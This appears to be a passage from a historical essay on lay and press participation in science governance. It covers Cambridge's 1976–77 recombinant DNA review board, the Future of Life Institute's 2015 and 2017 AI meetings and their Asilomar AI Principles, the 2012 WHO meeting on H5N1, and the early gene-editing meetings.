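The request for an environmental impact statement was unwelcome, but it proved useful to the NIH. Fredrickson called it "a nightmare" to apply environmental law, written with dams and mines in mind, to the conjectural hazards of a laboratory. In May 1977 opponents filed two lawsuits against the NIH, one of them to block a study meant to measure the risks. The NIH submitted its finished impact statement in its defence in that case. In March 1978 the court found that the agency had "taken a hard look" at the consequences and refused an injunction.

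### Cambridge halts the higher-risk work

On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the Cambridge city council held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work. A local weekly had published an exposé of the dispute inside the university. Members of Science for the People had written the open letter to Asilomar, and the group's *Current Opinion* describes overflow audiences at this hearing and at a second one on 7 July. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, high-school students opened the first hearing by singing "This Land Is Your Land", and a former Harvard professor remembered a city official dressed as the American flag.

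Harvard scientists told the council that the research might lead to a cure for cancer. Opponents warned that new organisms could escape and infect the neighbours. Mayor Alfred Vellucci sided with the opponents. He later compared the danger to the mysterious disease that had just struck an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, and said he wanted "a 100 per cent guarantee" of safety before he would vote for the research. Nobody could honestly give him one, since even the NIH conceded in its impact statement that there was some probability of altered organisms getting out.

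At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt. It applied only to experiments that needed the two higher of the NIH's four levels of physical containment. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, explains the levels:

- **P1** is an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- **P2** adds safety cabinets for some procedures.
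- **P3** adds, among other things, an inward flow of air through the whole room.
- **P4** confines all experiments to airtight cabinets, where scientists work through built-in gloves.

The council later extended the halt by three months and then by another 30 days, so the P3 and P4 work stopped for seven months in total.

### Choosing the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. His letter of 6 August, in the records of the City of Cambridge (1976), gives his reasons for rejecting two designs. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would spend its time trying to sway the neutrals. A board of scientists would be no better, because the scientists were the ones who disagreed, and it would be hard to find any who knew the subject and had not made up their minds. He therefore approached residents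 "from different walks of life" himself. The selection depended on his judgment, unlike the random draws used for later citizens' panels.

Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, lists the people he chose:

- the city's health commissioner
- a doctor certified in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
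- a structural engineer
- a businessman and former mayor
- a former city councillor who had chaired the council's health committee
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- a specialist in urban and environmental policy at Tufts University

Later reports count eight members and name the businessman, Daniel Hayes, as chairman. They probably leave out the health commissioner, whom the board had to advise.

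*Biotechnology Facility Approval at the Local Level* (1990), a paper on the city's experience, describes the board as primarily lay, which is more careful than Sullivan's claim that all the members were laymen. The health commissioner and the infectious disease doctor were lay people only in a loose sense, though Talbot says that none of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. The doctor had some of the knowledge that Ephraim Anderson had found so scarce at Asilomar. The policy specialist, Sheldon Krimsky, later wrote the history that criticised Asilomar's guest list.

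Sullivan limited the board to one question, whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. He gave the members the NIH guidelines and a good deal of material from both sides. They could also hire scientific consultants with his approval, ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory plans, and take questions from residents, so they did not have to rely on what the universities or their critics chose to present.

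Talbot says the board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. That averages nearly four hours a week over the 20 weeks between its appointment and its report, and most members had other jobs. By comparison, the lawyers at Asilomar had one hour on the Wednesday night.

### What the board decided

The board reported on 21 December 1976 that P3 research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. The most important was that all P3 experiments use an "EK2" system, which the NIH did not require for every P3 experiment. This was a weakened strain of *E. coli* and matching carrier DNA with no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving in nature.

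When the council received the report on 5 January, prominent scientists on both sides praised it. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said that the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself" and had "exercised sober judgement". His praise counts for more than a supporter's would, because the decision had gone against him. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, objected only that the board had asked for more protection than P3 work needed. Dalton reports both reactions in *DNA, Eventually*.

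Hayes's answer to Meselson was that the board expected some experiments then confined to P4 laboratories might be moved down to P3, and it wanted a second safeguard in place if that happened. This was a good guess, because the NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments two years later. Hayes also said the rule would cause researchers little trouble, but this was more doubtful, because Fredrickson had warned in June that EK2 bacteria might grow so poorly, even in the laboratory, that some important research would be impossible.

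Hayes said that the board's EK2 rule came from a University of Michigan study and its other precautions from groups that had also studied the subject. So the board showed that people without scientific training could compare expert proposals, choose among them and give reasons. It did not have to write safety rules from scratch, which the NIH's scientists had spent most of a year doing. But a citizens' board would seldom need to do that, and the first prediction was wrong about the task this board did have.

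### The ordinance

On 7 February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban. The council rejected it, and all nine members, including Vellucci, then approved the board's recommendations (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA work in the city, including work in private laboratories. The NIH could impose the guidelines only on institutions it funded.

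The ordinance required safety training and a written manual, tests for antibiotic resistance, and an investigation of any unusual illness among laboratory workers. Institutions had to try to detect escaped bacteria in their workers' intestines. The ordinance also had a clause about rats and insects. Each institution's safety committee needed a representative of the technicians and at least one community member with no ties to the institution. A new city committee could inspect laboratories, and the city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories.

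Time described these standards as only slightly stricter than the NIH's and said that most scientists were relieved. That is fair for most of the ordinance, but the ordinance also prohibited any experiment that the NIH considered more hazardous than P3 with EK2, which ruled out P4 research in Cambridge.

In July, the same nine-member council had split 5–4 over a three-month pause. Seven months later, with the board's report in front of it, no member voted against allowing the research. The new federal guidelines may also have reassured some members, so the change can't be credited entirely to the board.

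A later version of the ordinance, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), still requires all recombinant DNA work in the city to follow the NIH guidelines.

### Outsiders join the permanent committees

In 1976 the NIH declined to require outsiders on local safety committees. It reversed that decision when it revised its guidelines in December 1978, almost two years after Cambridge began requiring an outsider. Each committee now needed at least two members with no ties to the institution, to represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment.

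The NIH's own committee started with 14 members, all scientists. In 1976, at its own suggestion, it gained two laymen, a professor of government and a bioethicist. The 1978 revision expanded it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, professional standards, public attitudes, the environment, public health, occupational health or a related field.

The order came from Joseph Califano, Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, whose department included the NIH. Before he issued it, the NIH mailed the proposed revision, which filled 136 pages of the official gazette, to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. Califano's chief lawyer then held a public hearing in September 1978. Califano also took over the NIH director's power to appoint members, and a former congressman, Ray Thornton, became chairman.

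An environmental lawyer, a specialist in occupational health or a professor of ethics could fill one of the six reserved seats, so these were not really seats for the general public. The two community members on each local committee came closer to what Science for the People had demanded, although the institution's scientists could still outnumber them.

Fredrickson, like Berg, had doubted that laymen could fully assess the technology, but he later changed his mind. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he saw that the new members, under Thornton, helped to calm the political dispute. That is a reason to think the change helped politically, but it is little evidence of whether they improved the committee's technical advice.

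Public participation did not stop the research. The 1978 revision of the NIH guidelines exempted some experiments and relaxed the rules for many others. The enlarged committee then considered further changes at open meetings where members of the public could speak. By Talbot's account, the NIH amended the guidelines about every three months until at least August 1982, mostly to loosen them. The non-scientists, who held as few as six of the 25 votes, could not have blocked this alone, but the committee that included them kept recommending fewer restrictions as the evidence of safety grew.

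The second prediction was mostly wrong. Berg's colleagues had feared "restrictions or even prohibitions", and Cambridge did impose a seven-month halt and a permanent limit on the riskiest work. But neither the city nor the NIH banned the research as a whole.

### What it cost the scientists

Scientists complained most about delay. Fredrickson wrote that the guidelines were practically frozen for two and a half years after June 1976, while the science advanced. Researchers particularly disliked needing the NIH's approval for every change in an ongoing project. By the start of 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm in 1973, worried that the NIH committee was turning into a "ponderous" regulatory agency. Berg recalled that many scientists grew impatient with the long public arguments, though he thought the scientists had gained from them in the end.

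Fredrickson blamed the delay partly on environmental campaigners, who demanded ever more procedure. But he also blamed the NIH, which had issued the 1976 guidelines without any method for revising them, and the scientists who wrote them, who had not consulted enough experts on infection. Those experts would have known how unlikely it was that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic. A workshop reached that conclusion in June 1977, a year after the guidelines came out. So some of the unnecessary strictness came from inviting too few kinds of expert rather than from inviting the public. The detailed review that Califano's lawyer led in late 1978 added only "a few weeks" to the delay.

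In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most. Walters is an ethicist who took part in the 1976 review and later served three terms on the committee. His estimate includes the delay caused by the scientists' own caution, so lay involvement must account for less. Walters admired the process he had served in, and a molecular biologist whose work was delayed might have given a higher figure.

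In Cambridge the delay hardly affected Harvard, whose new P3 laboratories would not be ready until May or June 1977, but MIT had some ready by January and had to wait. There is less evidence about financial costs, although the University of Michigan's governing board limited the EK2 rule to P3 and P4 laboratories to save money, which suggests that the cost of the precaution was significant. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his working hours from 1976 to 1978.

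### Why Cambridge may be unusual

Cambridge was an unusual place to test what ordinary citizens can do. It had two leading research universities, and eminent scientists on both sides could attend a hearing without leaving town. The board's members were also unusually well prepared. They included a doctor, a nurse, an engineer and an academic, and several had experience of public office or committee work. A random sample of Americans would have included fewer such people, and many in it could not have spared 75 hours.

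Two things also made the board's task easier. The NIH had just published detailed rules, which the members could accept and add to. The members also had to decide only whether one class of experiment was safe enough for their city. A board asked whether anyone should alter genes at all might have split.

Other places reached similar results. Talbot names five more towns and cities, from Princeton to Berkeley, and two states that made the NIH guidelines compulsory. But several of the five are also university towns, and the list includes only places that adopted the guidelines, so it can't show how many others would have preferred a ban.

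## The Future of Life Institute's AI meetings, 2015 and 2017

In February 2009, 19 AI researchers spent a weekend at Asilomar discussing where their field might lead. They belonged to a panel of 25 that their professional association, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had set up the year before. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, explain that they chose the site partly as a reference to the 1975 conference but mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". The panel doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. One subgroup suggested telling the public why scientists felt comfortable. AAAI's page *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists no reporters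 among the attendees. The first news story on the page gave nearly the opposite of the message the panel wanted people to hear. It appeared in the *New York Times* five months after the meeting, under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

By 2015, many AI researchers had become more worried. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a conference in Puerto Rico that January, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. Now progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

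The Future of Life Institute organised the conference. Entrepreneurs and academics had founded the non-profit the year before to reduce large-scale risks from new technology. The institute did not make the conference public until it was over, admitted no media, and applied its own strict version of the Chatham House Rule. It said the purpose was "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions".

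The organisers did not say what participants might have been afraid to discuss, but a story from their next conference suggests one possibility. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), the blogger Scott Siskind describes a talk there about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research. The speaker mentioned a young researcher who had kept his interest in the subject secret from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly working on it too. People in that position might well avoid a reporter, but they were hiding their interest from colleagues, and would only feel safe at a conference if most of the colleagues there were sympathetic. The choice of guests may have encouraged candour as much as the ban on the press did.

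Outsiders learned about the Puerto Rico meeting from what the institute released afterwards, including many of the speakers' slides, a list of research priorities and an open letter on beneficial AI. A second letter, on autonomous weapons, followed. Experts wrote both letters before the public could sign them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), tens of thousands of people supported the two letters.

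### The guests at Beneficial AI 2017

The Future of Life Institute held its second conference, Beneficial AI 2017, at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017, straight after a workshop for researchers whose work it funded. Its *Asilomar AI Principles* says such conferences are "invite-only" because the institute believes that meetings of experts can significantly improve common understanding.

The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) contains about 150 biographies, so the meeting was about as big as the one in 1975. Ten guests worked for DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, and six for OpenAI, which was little more than a year old. Elon Musk attended, as did the head of AI research at Facebook, the chief scientist of Baidu, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. Anthony Romero, executive director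 of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and Stephen Goose, who ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch, came from large campaigning organisations.

The organisers did not require technical knowledge. Siskind, a psychiatrist, tried to decline, saying he was "totally unqualified" and had never programmed anything more complicated than "HELLO WORLD", but they told him they wanted people from diverse fields. He shared a car from the airport with two computer scientists, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector. He was not a typical member of the public, however, since his biography mentions an interest in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and gives the address of his blog.

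He also noticed that most attendees were American or European, which the later critics did not emphasise. When the attendees discussed how to prevent an AI arms race, they realised they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. He asked his blog's readers for introductions.

In *Beneficial AI 2017*, the organisers' page for the conference, Conn (2017) thanks five sponsors, all of whom were represented on the guest list. Musk, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the investor Alexander Tamas attended. The other two sponsors, a grant-making organisation and a research centre at MIT, had senior people there.

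### The "FrieNDA"

Participants were under an informal promise of confidentiality that the organisers called a "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). The institute expected to post almost everything, but would post a talk only if the speaker approved. The programme on Conn's page links to videos of all eight panels and all the talks except those by Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, and Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons. The missing links don't necessarily mean that either speaker refused.

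Unlike an embargo, asking for consent afterwards lets speakers talk first and decide later whether outsiders should hear what they said. Nearly all of them agreed, so people can now watch most of what reporters in the hall would have heard from the stage. Reporters would have learned more in the breakout groups, where participants argued over the principles. The programme has no recordings of those groups.

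Siskind understood the policy to discourage any "blow-by-blow description of who said what", so that nobody would worry about how their words might be "reported". This is close to the real Chatham House Rule, except that the institute published everyone's names, so the policy didn't protect anonymity very well. When Siskind praised an unnamed Harvard philosophy professor who had moderated his lunch table, commenters on Slate Star Codex tried to guess who it was, and one used the published biographies to suggest a likely name.

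### How the 23 principles were adopted

The conference's main product was a list of 23 principles for AI research and development. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) says the aim was to discern the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist", and describes the process:

1. The organisers reviewed existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, and compiled a long list of views on how to manage it.
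2. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into a draft set of principles.
3. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and further principles. The organisers then revised the draft significantly.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised draft. They came up with new principles, better wording and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle.
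5. The organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

The 2017 procedure was more orderly than the rushed show of hands in 1975, because participants saw a draft in advance and gave their views on each principle separately.

But a 90% threshold makes it easy to block a principle. If 150 people vote, 16 opponents are enough, and 16 of the guests worked for DeepMind or OpenAI. There is no evidence that they voted together, or that anyone tried to block a principle. The two campaigners could not have blocked one on their own, and they could have added one only by persuading nearly everybody else, including the companies' staff.

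The threshold also favours statements that are hard to disagree with. Under one principle, "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", and under another, AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. Siskind called most of the drafts "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious that "a bunch of geniuses" were debating them over lunch. Some people rolled their eyes at the project and others became very emotional about it. His girlfriend reported that other tables "did everything short of come to blows", though the discussion at his own table was reasonable.

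The experts disagreed, but the institute's account does not give the vote count for any single principle or list the versions that failed. A reporter at those tables could have told readers what the disagreements were, as reporters did in 1975.

Siskind thought the conference had been very successful at making research on AI safety respectable. It let everyone see that everyone else considered the subject worthwhile, he wrote, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Dworkin had complained of something similar about the 1975 conference, though Siskind was more amused than alarmed.

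### Stilgoe and Maynard's criticism

In February 2017, Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard, two scholars of science and society, criticised the meeting in the *Guardian*. They objected that it included no members of the public, no journalists and few experts in responsible innovation, the study of how to develop technology with society's interests in mind. They also thought the principles were short on accountability.

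Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, had been one of the guests, which makes him a better witness than most critics of closed meetings. He was also one of the few guests with the kind of expertise he said was scarce. The published biographies allow a rough check of the complaints about attendance.

| Kind of outsider | On the 2017 list |
| --- | --- |
| Reporters attending for a news organisation | None |
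| Bloggers and podcasters | Scott Siskind, Sam Harris |
| Senior staff of large campaigning organisations | Anthony Romero, Stephen Goose |
| People whose biographies mention responsible innovation or development | Andrew Maynard, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| Citizens attending simply as members of the public | None |

The complaint about journalists is justified. Several guests wrote for the public, but none of the biographies describes a working reporter. Jack Clark had recently covered AI for Bloomberg, but he attended as OpenAI's director of strategy and communications. Maynard himself wrote a regular column for The Conversation, a news website. Ariel Conn, who later published interviews with participants, ran the institute's digital media. Siskind came closest to doing a reporter's job, and his account is funnier and less respectful than anything the institute published. But he was a guest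 who had accepted his hosts' rules, and no editor expected him to find out what had gone wrong.

The criticism about the public is right about unaffiliated citizens but too sweeping if "the public" includes civil society groups. Romero and Goose both spoke on a panel about policy and governance. However, the panel was on Sunday morning, and the programme lists the breakout sessions on Friday and Saturday afternoons. Unless they also joined those sessions, Romero and Goose spoke after most of the discussion of the principles was over.

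Whether there were "few" experts in responsible innovation depends on how broadly one defines the field. Only two guests' biographies use that term or a similar one, but at least six other guests studied the ethics, law or social effects of technology, among them Kate Crawford, Ryan Calo and Wendell Wallach. The organisers recruited more widely than Berg did in 1975.

The fourth complaint is about the text of the principles, which are voluntary and carry no penalty for a company that signs and then ignores them. Two of them call for transparency, one about why an AI system has caused harm and the other about AI's part in judicial decisions. Neither would let an outsider check whether a developer was following the other 21.

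The institute's stated purpose partly answers the critics. If the aim was to find out what the AI community agreed on, the institute had no more need to invite the public than someone surveying doctors would. That defence does not explain the absence of reporters, who could have watched without affecting the result. It also works only as long as people treat the principles as one profession's opinion.

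### What the attendees said

Most of the published defences come from interviews on the institute's own website with people who had attended and signed. They contain little about reporters or lay people, but a good deal about the variety of experts. In *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017), Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, calls the "mixture of people" from industry, academia and several disciplines a big highlight. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), praised the AI community's "strong leadership" in a statement (CSER, 2017) and looked forward to more partners from around the world joining.

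The philosopher Patrick Lin gave the fullest defence in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017). He liked hearing from people such as Sachs and Romero, who did not usually take part in conversations about AI. He also welcomed the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, because films shape how people think about AI and so Hollywood can help to steer it. This is a sensible reason to invite an actor, but Lin was treating the public as an audience to influence, much as the 2009 panel did when it proposed to reassure people. He did not suggest that experts might learn from the public.

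Lin argued that engineers have a moral duty to help deal with the effects of what they make, and cannot leave it all to lawyers and ethicists. He also described the principles as something like a "meta-analysis" of lists that other groups had published. If he was right, some of the ideas came from outside the conference.

He was less confident about what the principles would achieve. He thought "beneficial" needed a definition, since few things benefit everybody. He said principles were "much better than nothing", but that "we're going to be in for a rough ride" if they were the primary line of defence.

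Another signer, the computer scientist Dan Weld, agreed with a principle against assuming any upper limit on what AI could do, but it bothered him because he felt it implied an immediate danger from superhuman AI. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. The Future of Life Institute published his doubts next to the principles, which counts in its favour. His doubts also show that 90% support for a principle could include people who disliked what it seemed to imply.

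### An uninvited critic, and a later one

Bill Hibbard, who works on AI safety, went to the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico but was not invited to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) announced that he would not sign the principles. He argued that the actions of advanced AI would often be too complex and subtle for people to notice, so the public could know how AI was affecting them only if developers disclosed what every advanced system was for and how it worked. Otherwise, he wrote, people would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret some ambiguous principles reasonably.

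Hibbard anticipated the objection that disclosure would teach bad actors to build dangerous AI, an argument about information hazards. He replied that algorithms gave only a small advantage, since builders also needed data and large amounts of computing power, and that governments could detect them by their use of both. He answered the objection that companies would lose their competitive edge by saying that the stakes were too high for that to matter.

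He and two colleagues had called for this kind of transparency in 2016, and he wrote that any of them could have argued for it at Asilomar. They might have got a principle onto the list for the final survey. It would have been much harder to pass, because it would have required companies to reveal their methods, and many voters worked for those companies.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, compared the AI principles with the history of recombinant DNA. They argued that the process restricted public engagement, strengthened industry's control over AI governance, and promoted longtermism, a movement that gives great weight to protecting people in the distant future. They wrongly put attendance at more than 1,000, about seven times the number of attendee biographies, and wrongly described the sessions as partly about "ways to circumvent regulation". According to the programme,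 the session on law was about how to make legal systems and treaties "more fair, ethical and efficient".

In 2000 many of the original Asilomar organisers met again with philosophers, historians, lawyers and officials, and they agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited new technologies. They wanted later meetings to include a wider range of values, perspectives and expertise. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute followed the advice about expertise by bringing in economists, ethicists and lawyers, but it included nobody to speak simply as a member of the public.

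### What became of the principles

The institute hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion", and once the list was finished it set up online forums where anyone could comment. Under the rules in the institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, moderators would reject comments that were rude, off topic or too long, or that did not address the subject "in a scientific and rational manner". The institute welcomed disagreement, but its rules did not mention any way for a comment to change the principles.

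Anyone could sign the Asilomar AI Principles. CSER counted more than 1,500 signatures by the end of January 2017, and Gizmodo soon reported nearly 2,300. In August 2018 the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) named well-known supporters, including Romero, and mentioned "more than 3,800 other AI researchers and experts". That description was generous, since a California resolution five years later, reproduced in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), counted 1,797 AI researchers and 3,923 other signers. At least 2,000 of the 3,800 people in 2018 must therefore have been signers other than AI researchers, whatever expertise they had.

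In March 2023 the institute also cited the principles in an open letter that asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Blue and Hogan point out that the letter called the principles "widely-endorsed" and quoted the principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources".

On 30 August 2018 the California Senate voted 39 to 0 for a resolution endorsing the principles, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018). Approval by elected representatives gave the principles some of the democratic backing that the conference lacked. But the legislators voted on a finished list, with no record of the alternatives the experts had rejected.

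In 2023 the California State Assembly considered a virtually identical resolution, which supported the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and "related public policy". By then, people were treating the principles as much more than the shared opinion of one profession. According to an analysis for the Assembly, they were as relevant as ever, even though six years amounted to "several lifetimes" in technology. That may be true, but very general principles stay relevant more easily. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to 0. The last action recorded by CalMatters (2023) is its referral to a Senate committee on 23 August 2023.

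## Closed and open meetings on influenza and the human genome, 2012 to 2023

The Future of Life Institute kept reporters out of its 2015 meeting so that people would speak candidly. Organisers in the life sciences have given other reasons for closing meetings. The World Health Organization (WHO) kept a 2012 meeting on bird flu closed because of sensitive data, and the hosts of a closed meeting at Harvard in 2016 cited a journal's publication rules. Scientists concerned with gene editing, which changes DNA at chosen points in a living cell, first held a small private meeting and later held large summits that anyone could watch online.

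| Meeting | Size | Who could watch | Reason for closing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, February 2012 (bird flu) | 22 | Participants only | Sensitive unpublished data |
| Napa, January 2015 (gene editing) | Fewer than 20 | Participants only | A small first discussion |
| Washington, December 2015 (gene editing) | Several hundred | Reporters, and anyone online | Open |
| Harvard, May 2016 (genome synthesis) | 130 to 150 | Participants, and perhaps a few reporters | A paper under review, and candour |
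| Hong Kong, November 2018 (gene editing) | Several hundred | Reporters, and anyone online | Open |
| London, March 2023 (gene editing) | Several hundred | Reporters, and anyone online | Open |

### Geneva, 2012: sensitive data

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. The natural virus seldom infects people, but it had killed about half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it since 2003, according to a Reuters report carried by NewsDay (2012). The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether journals should publish the work. The board unanimously advised *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its members called this "an unprecedented recommendation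 for work in the life sciences" in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

Many flu researchers wanted full publication, and the WHO called a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to break the deadlock. Journalists and the public could not attend, as Scudellari reported in *Experts Debate H5N1 Research*, but the WHO had announced the meeting in January, released the participants' names on the first day and briefed the press at the end. Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official in charge, told scientists in an email afterwards that the session was closed because it included a review of sensitive unpublished data "at the heart of the controversy".

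CIDRAP's *Biosecurity panel chief voices mixed reaction to WHO meeting* (2012) describes the email. CIDRAP is a research centre at the University of Minnesota. Its head, Michael Osterholm, sat on the biosecurity board, so its news service was close to one side of the dispute, though it reported Fukuda's argument at length.

The blog Avian Flu Diary (2012) copied the full list of the 22 participants and their posts. Twelve came from influenza or virology laboratories: Fouchier, Kawaoka, the head of Fouchier's institute, seven scientists from the WHO's own influenza centres and reference laboratories, and the heads of virology at institutes in Vietnam and Indonesia. Six more came from health ministries, research agencies and public health institutes. The last four were one editor each from *Nature* and *Science*, a South African professor of ethics and health law, and the board's acting chair,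 Paul Keim. Reuters described the gathering as one of flu experts and "US security officials", but the only participant whose post might count as a security post was Keim, a microbiologist.

According to Reuters, an unnamed scientist close to the board complained that "flu people" had dominated the meeting and had a vested interest in keeping such research going. The list of participants supports the first claim. On the second, at least six of the 22 had a direct connection with the two studies. Two had led them, one headed the institute where Fouchier worked, one (Anthony Fauci) ran the US agency that had paid for them, and two edited the journals that planned to publish them.

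Fukuda said the WHO had picked people largely because they had played some part in the research, had helped supply the original viruses, or might help carry out a solution. He also said he had never meant the meeting to be a broad debate about science and security. These criteria are practical, but they more or less guarantee that most of the guests will be insiders. Berg's 1975 rule of choosing people for their expertise or involvement in the science had the same effect.

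### What the 22 agreed on

The participants favoured extending a pause that flu researchers had declared in January. They also favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They rejected the board's plan to print shortened versions and give the details only to people who needed them. According to the WHO's consensus points, reprinted in The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), nobody could set up such a system quickly enough under so many countries' laws.

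Fukuda told reporters that Keim and Fauci had not supported full publication. He also said everyone had agreed that they could not quickly set up a way to share the missing details, as CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) records. But four days later Keim said he was disappointed that the others did not want to publish shortened papers soon. The global health writer Laurie Garrett, who admitted having no inside information, thought Fukuda was wrong to call the WHO's conclusions unanimous and that even "consensus" was a risky word. The law professor David Fidler, in *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research*, could not tell whether the two Americans had agreed to drop the board's plan or had lost the argument. A reporter at the meeting could have clarified this without publishing anything about the viruses.

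It was reasonable to keep reporters out while Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished results, since nobody had yet decided whether the details were an information hazard. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* quotes the biodefence expert Richard Ebright, who pointed out that many flu researchers had already seen the papers, so little secrecy was left to protect. Still, giving the papers to the world's press would have spread them more widely than showing them to colleagues. But the participants also discussed whether to extend the pause, how to review laboratory safety and how to explain the work to the public, and they could have held at least some of those discussions in front of reporters.

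Secrecy is an even weaker reason for the narrow guest list, because a specialist in laboratory accidents or bioterrorism can keep a secret as well as a virologist. The need to protect sensitive data explains why there were no journalists in Geneva, but not why there were twelve people from virus laboratories and one ethicist.

The participants wanted a communications plan to raise public understanding of the studies and of "the rationale for their publication" before the papers came out. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, feared that the WHO would try to "educate" people out of their concerns. He said that specialists call this approach "decide, announce, defend" and that it does not work. In his view, "How safe is safe enough?" was a question about values, and experts with a stake in the answer should not settle it for everyone else.

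Fukuda promised that later meetings would discuss the wider questions with a broader range of people. The WHO held one a year later, in February 2013, and invited people from public health, science, research policy, security, ethics, communications and international agencies, according to the notice in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* (2013). By then both journals had published the papers, and flu researchers had ended their pause the month before, so the broader group could discuss future experiments but could not affect the two decisions that had caused the argument.

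### The biosecurity board's own closed meeting

After the Geneva meeting, the US government asked the NSABB to reconsider. The board met in private at the end of March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

Osterholm then wrote to the National Institutes of Health that the organisers had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". Someone leaked his letter to *Nature*. According to Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, Osterholm complained that too many of the experts did this kind of research themselves and that nobody who tracked influenza outbreaks on the front line was present. He had recommended several disinterested scientists, but the organisers had not invited them. He also called the classified security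 briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever attended.

Osterholm supported flu research of this kind in general, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as an opponent's excuse. He wanted more of the right experts, as Ephraim Anderson had at Asilomar, and did not ask for lay people or the press to attend. The leak shows one drawback of closed meetings, because outsiders heard about the meeting's balance from an aggrieved member's letter and had no record to check it against.

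### From Napa to Washington, 2015

By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it fairly easy to alter DNA, and scientists could foresee someone using it on human embryos. A child born from an edited embryo could pass the changes to later generations. That January the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, gathered a small group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists in Napa, California. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference, took part.

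No reporters covered the discussion. In an article published in *Science* in March, the participants strongly discouraged using the technique to make heritable changes in patients and asked for a larger international meeting. The public therefore waited about two months to learn what they thought.

Closing the meeting seems to have done little harm, mainly because the group did not try to settle the matter. Its most important proposal was a bigger meeting, which took place before the end of the year. The one lasting effect of the privacy was that fewer than 20 people, nearly all American, set out the questions that the bigger meeting took up.

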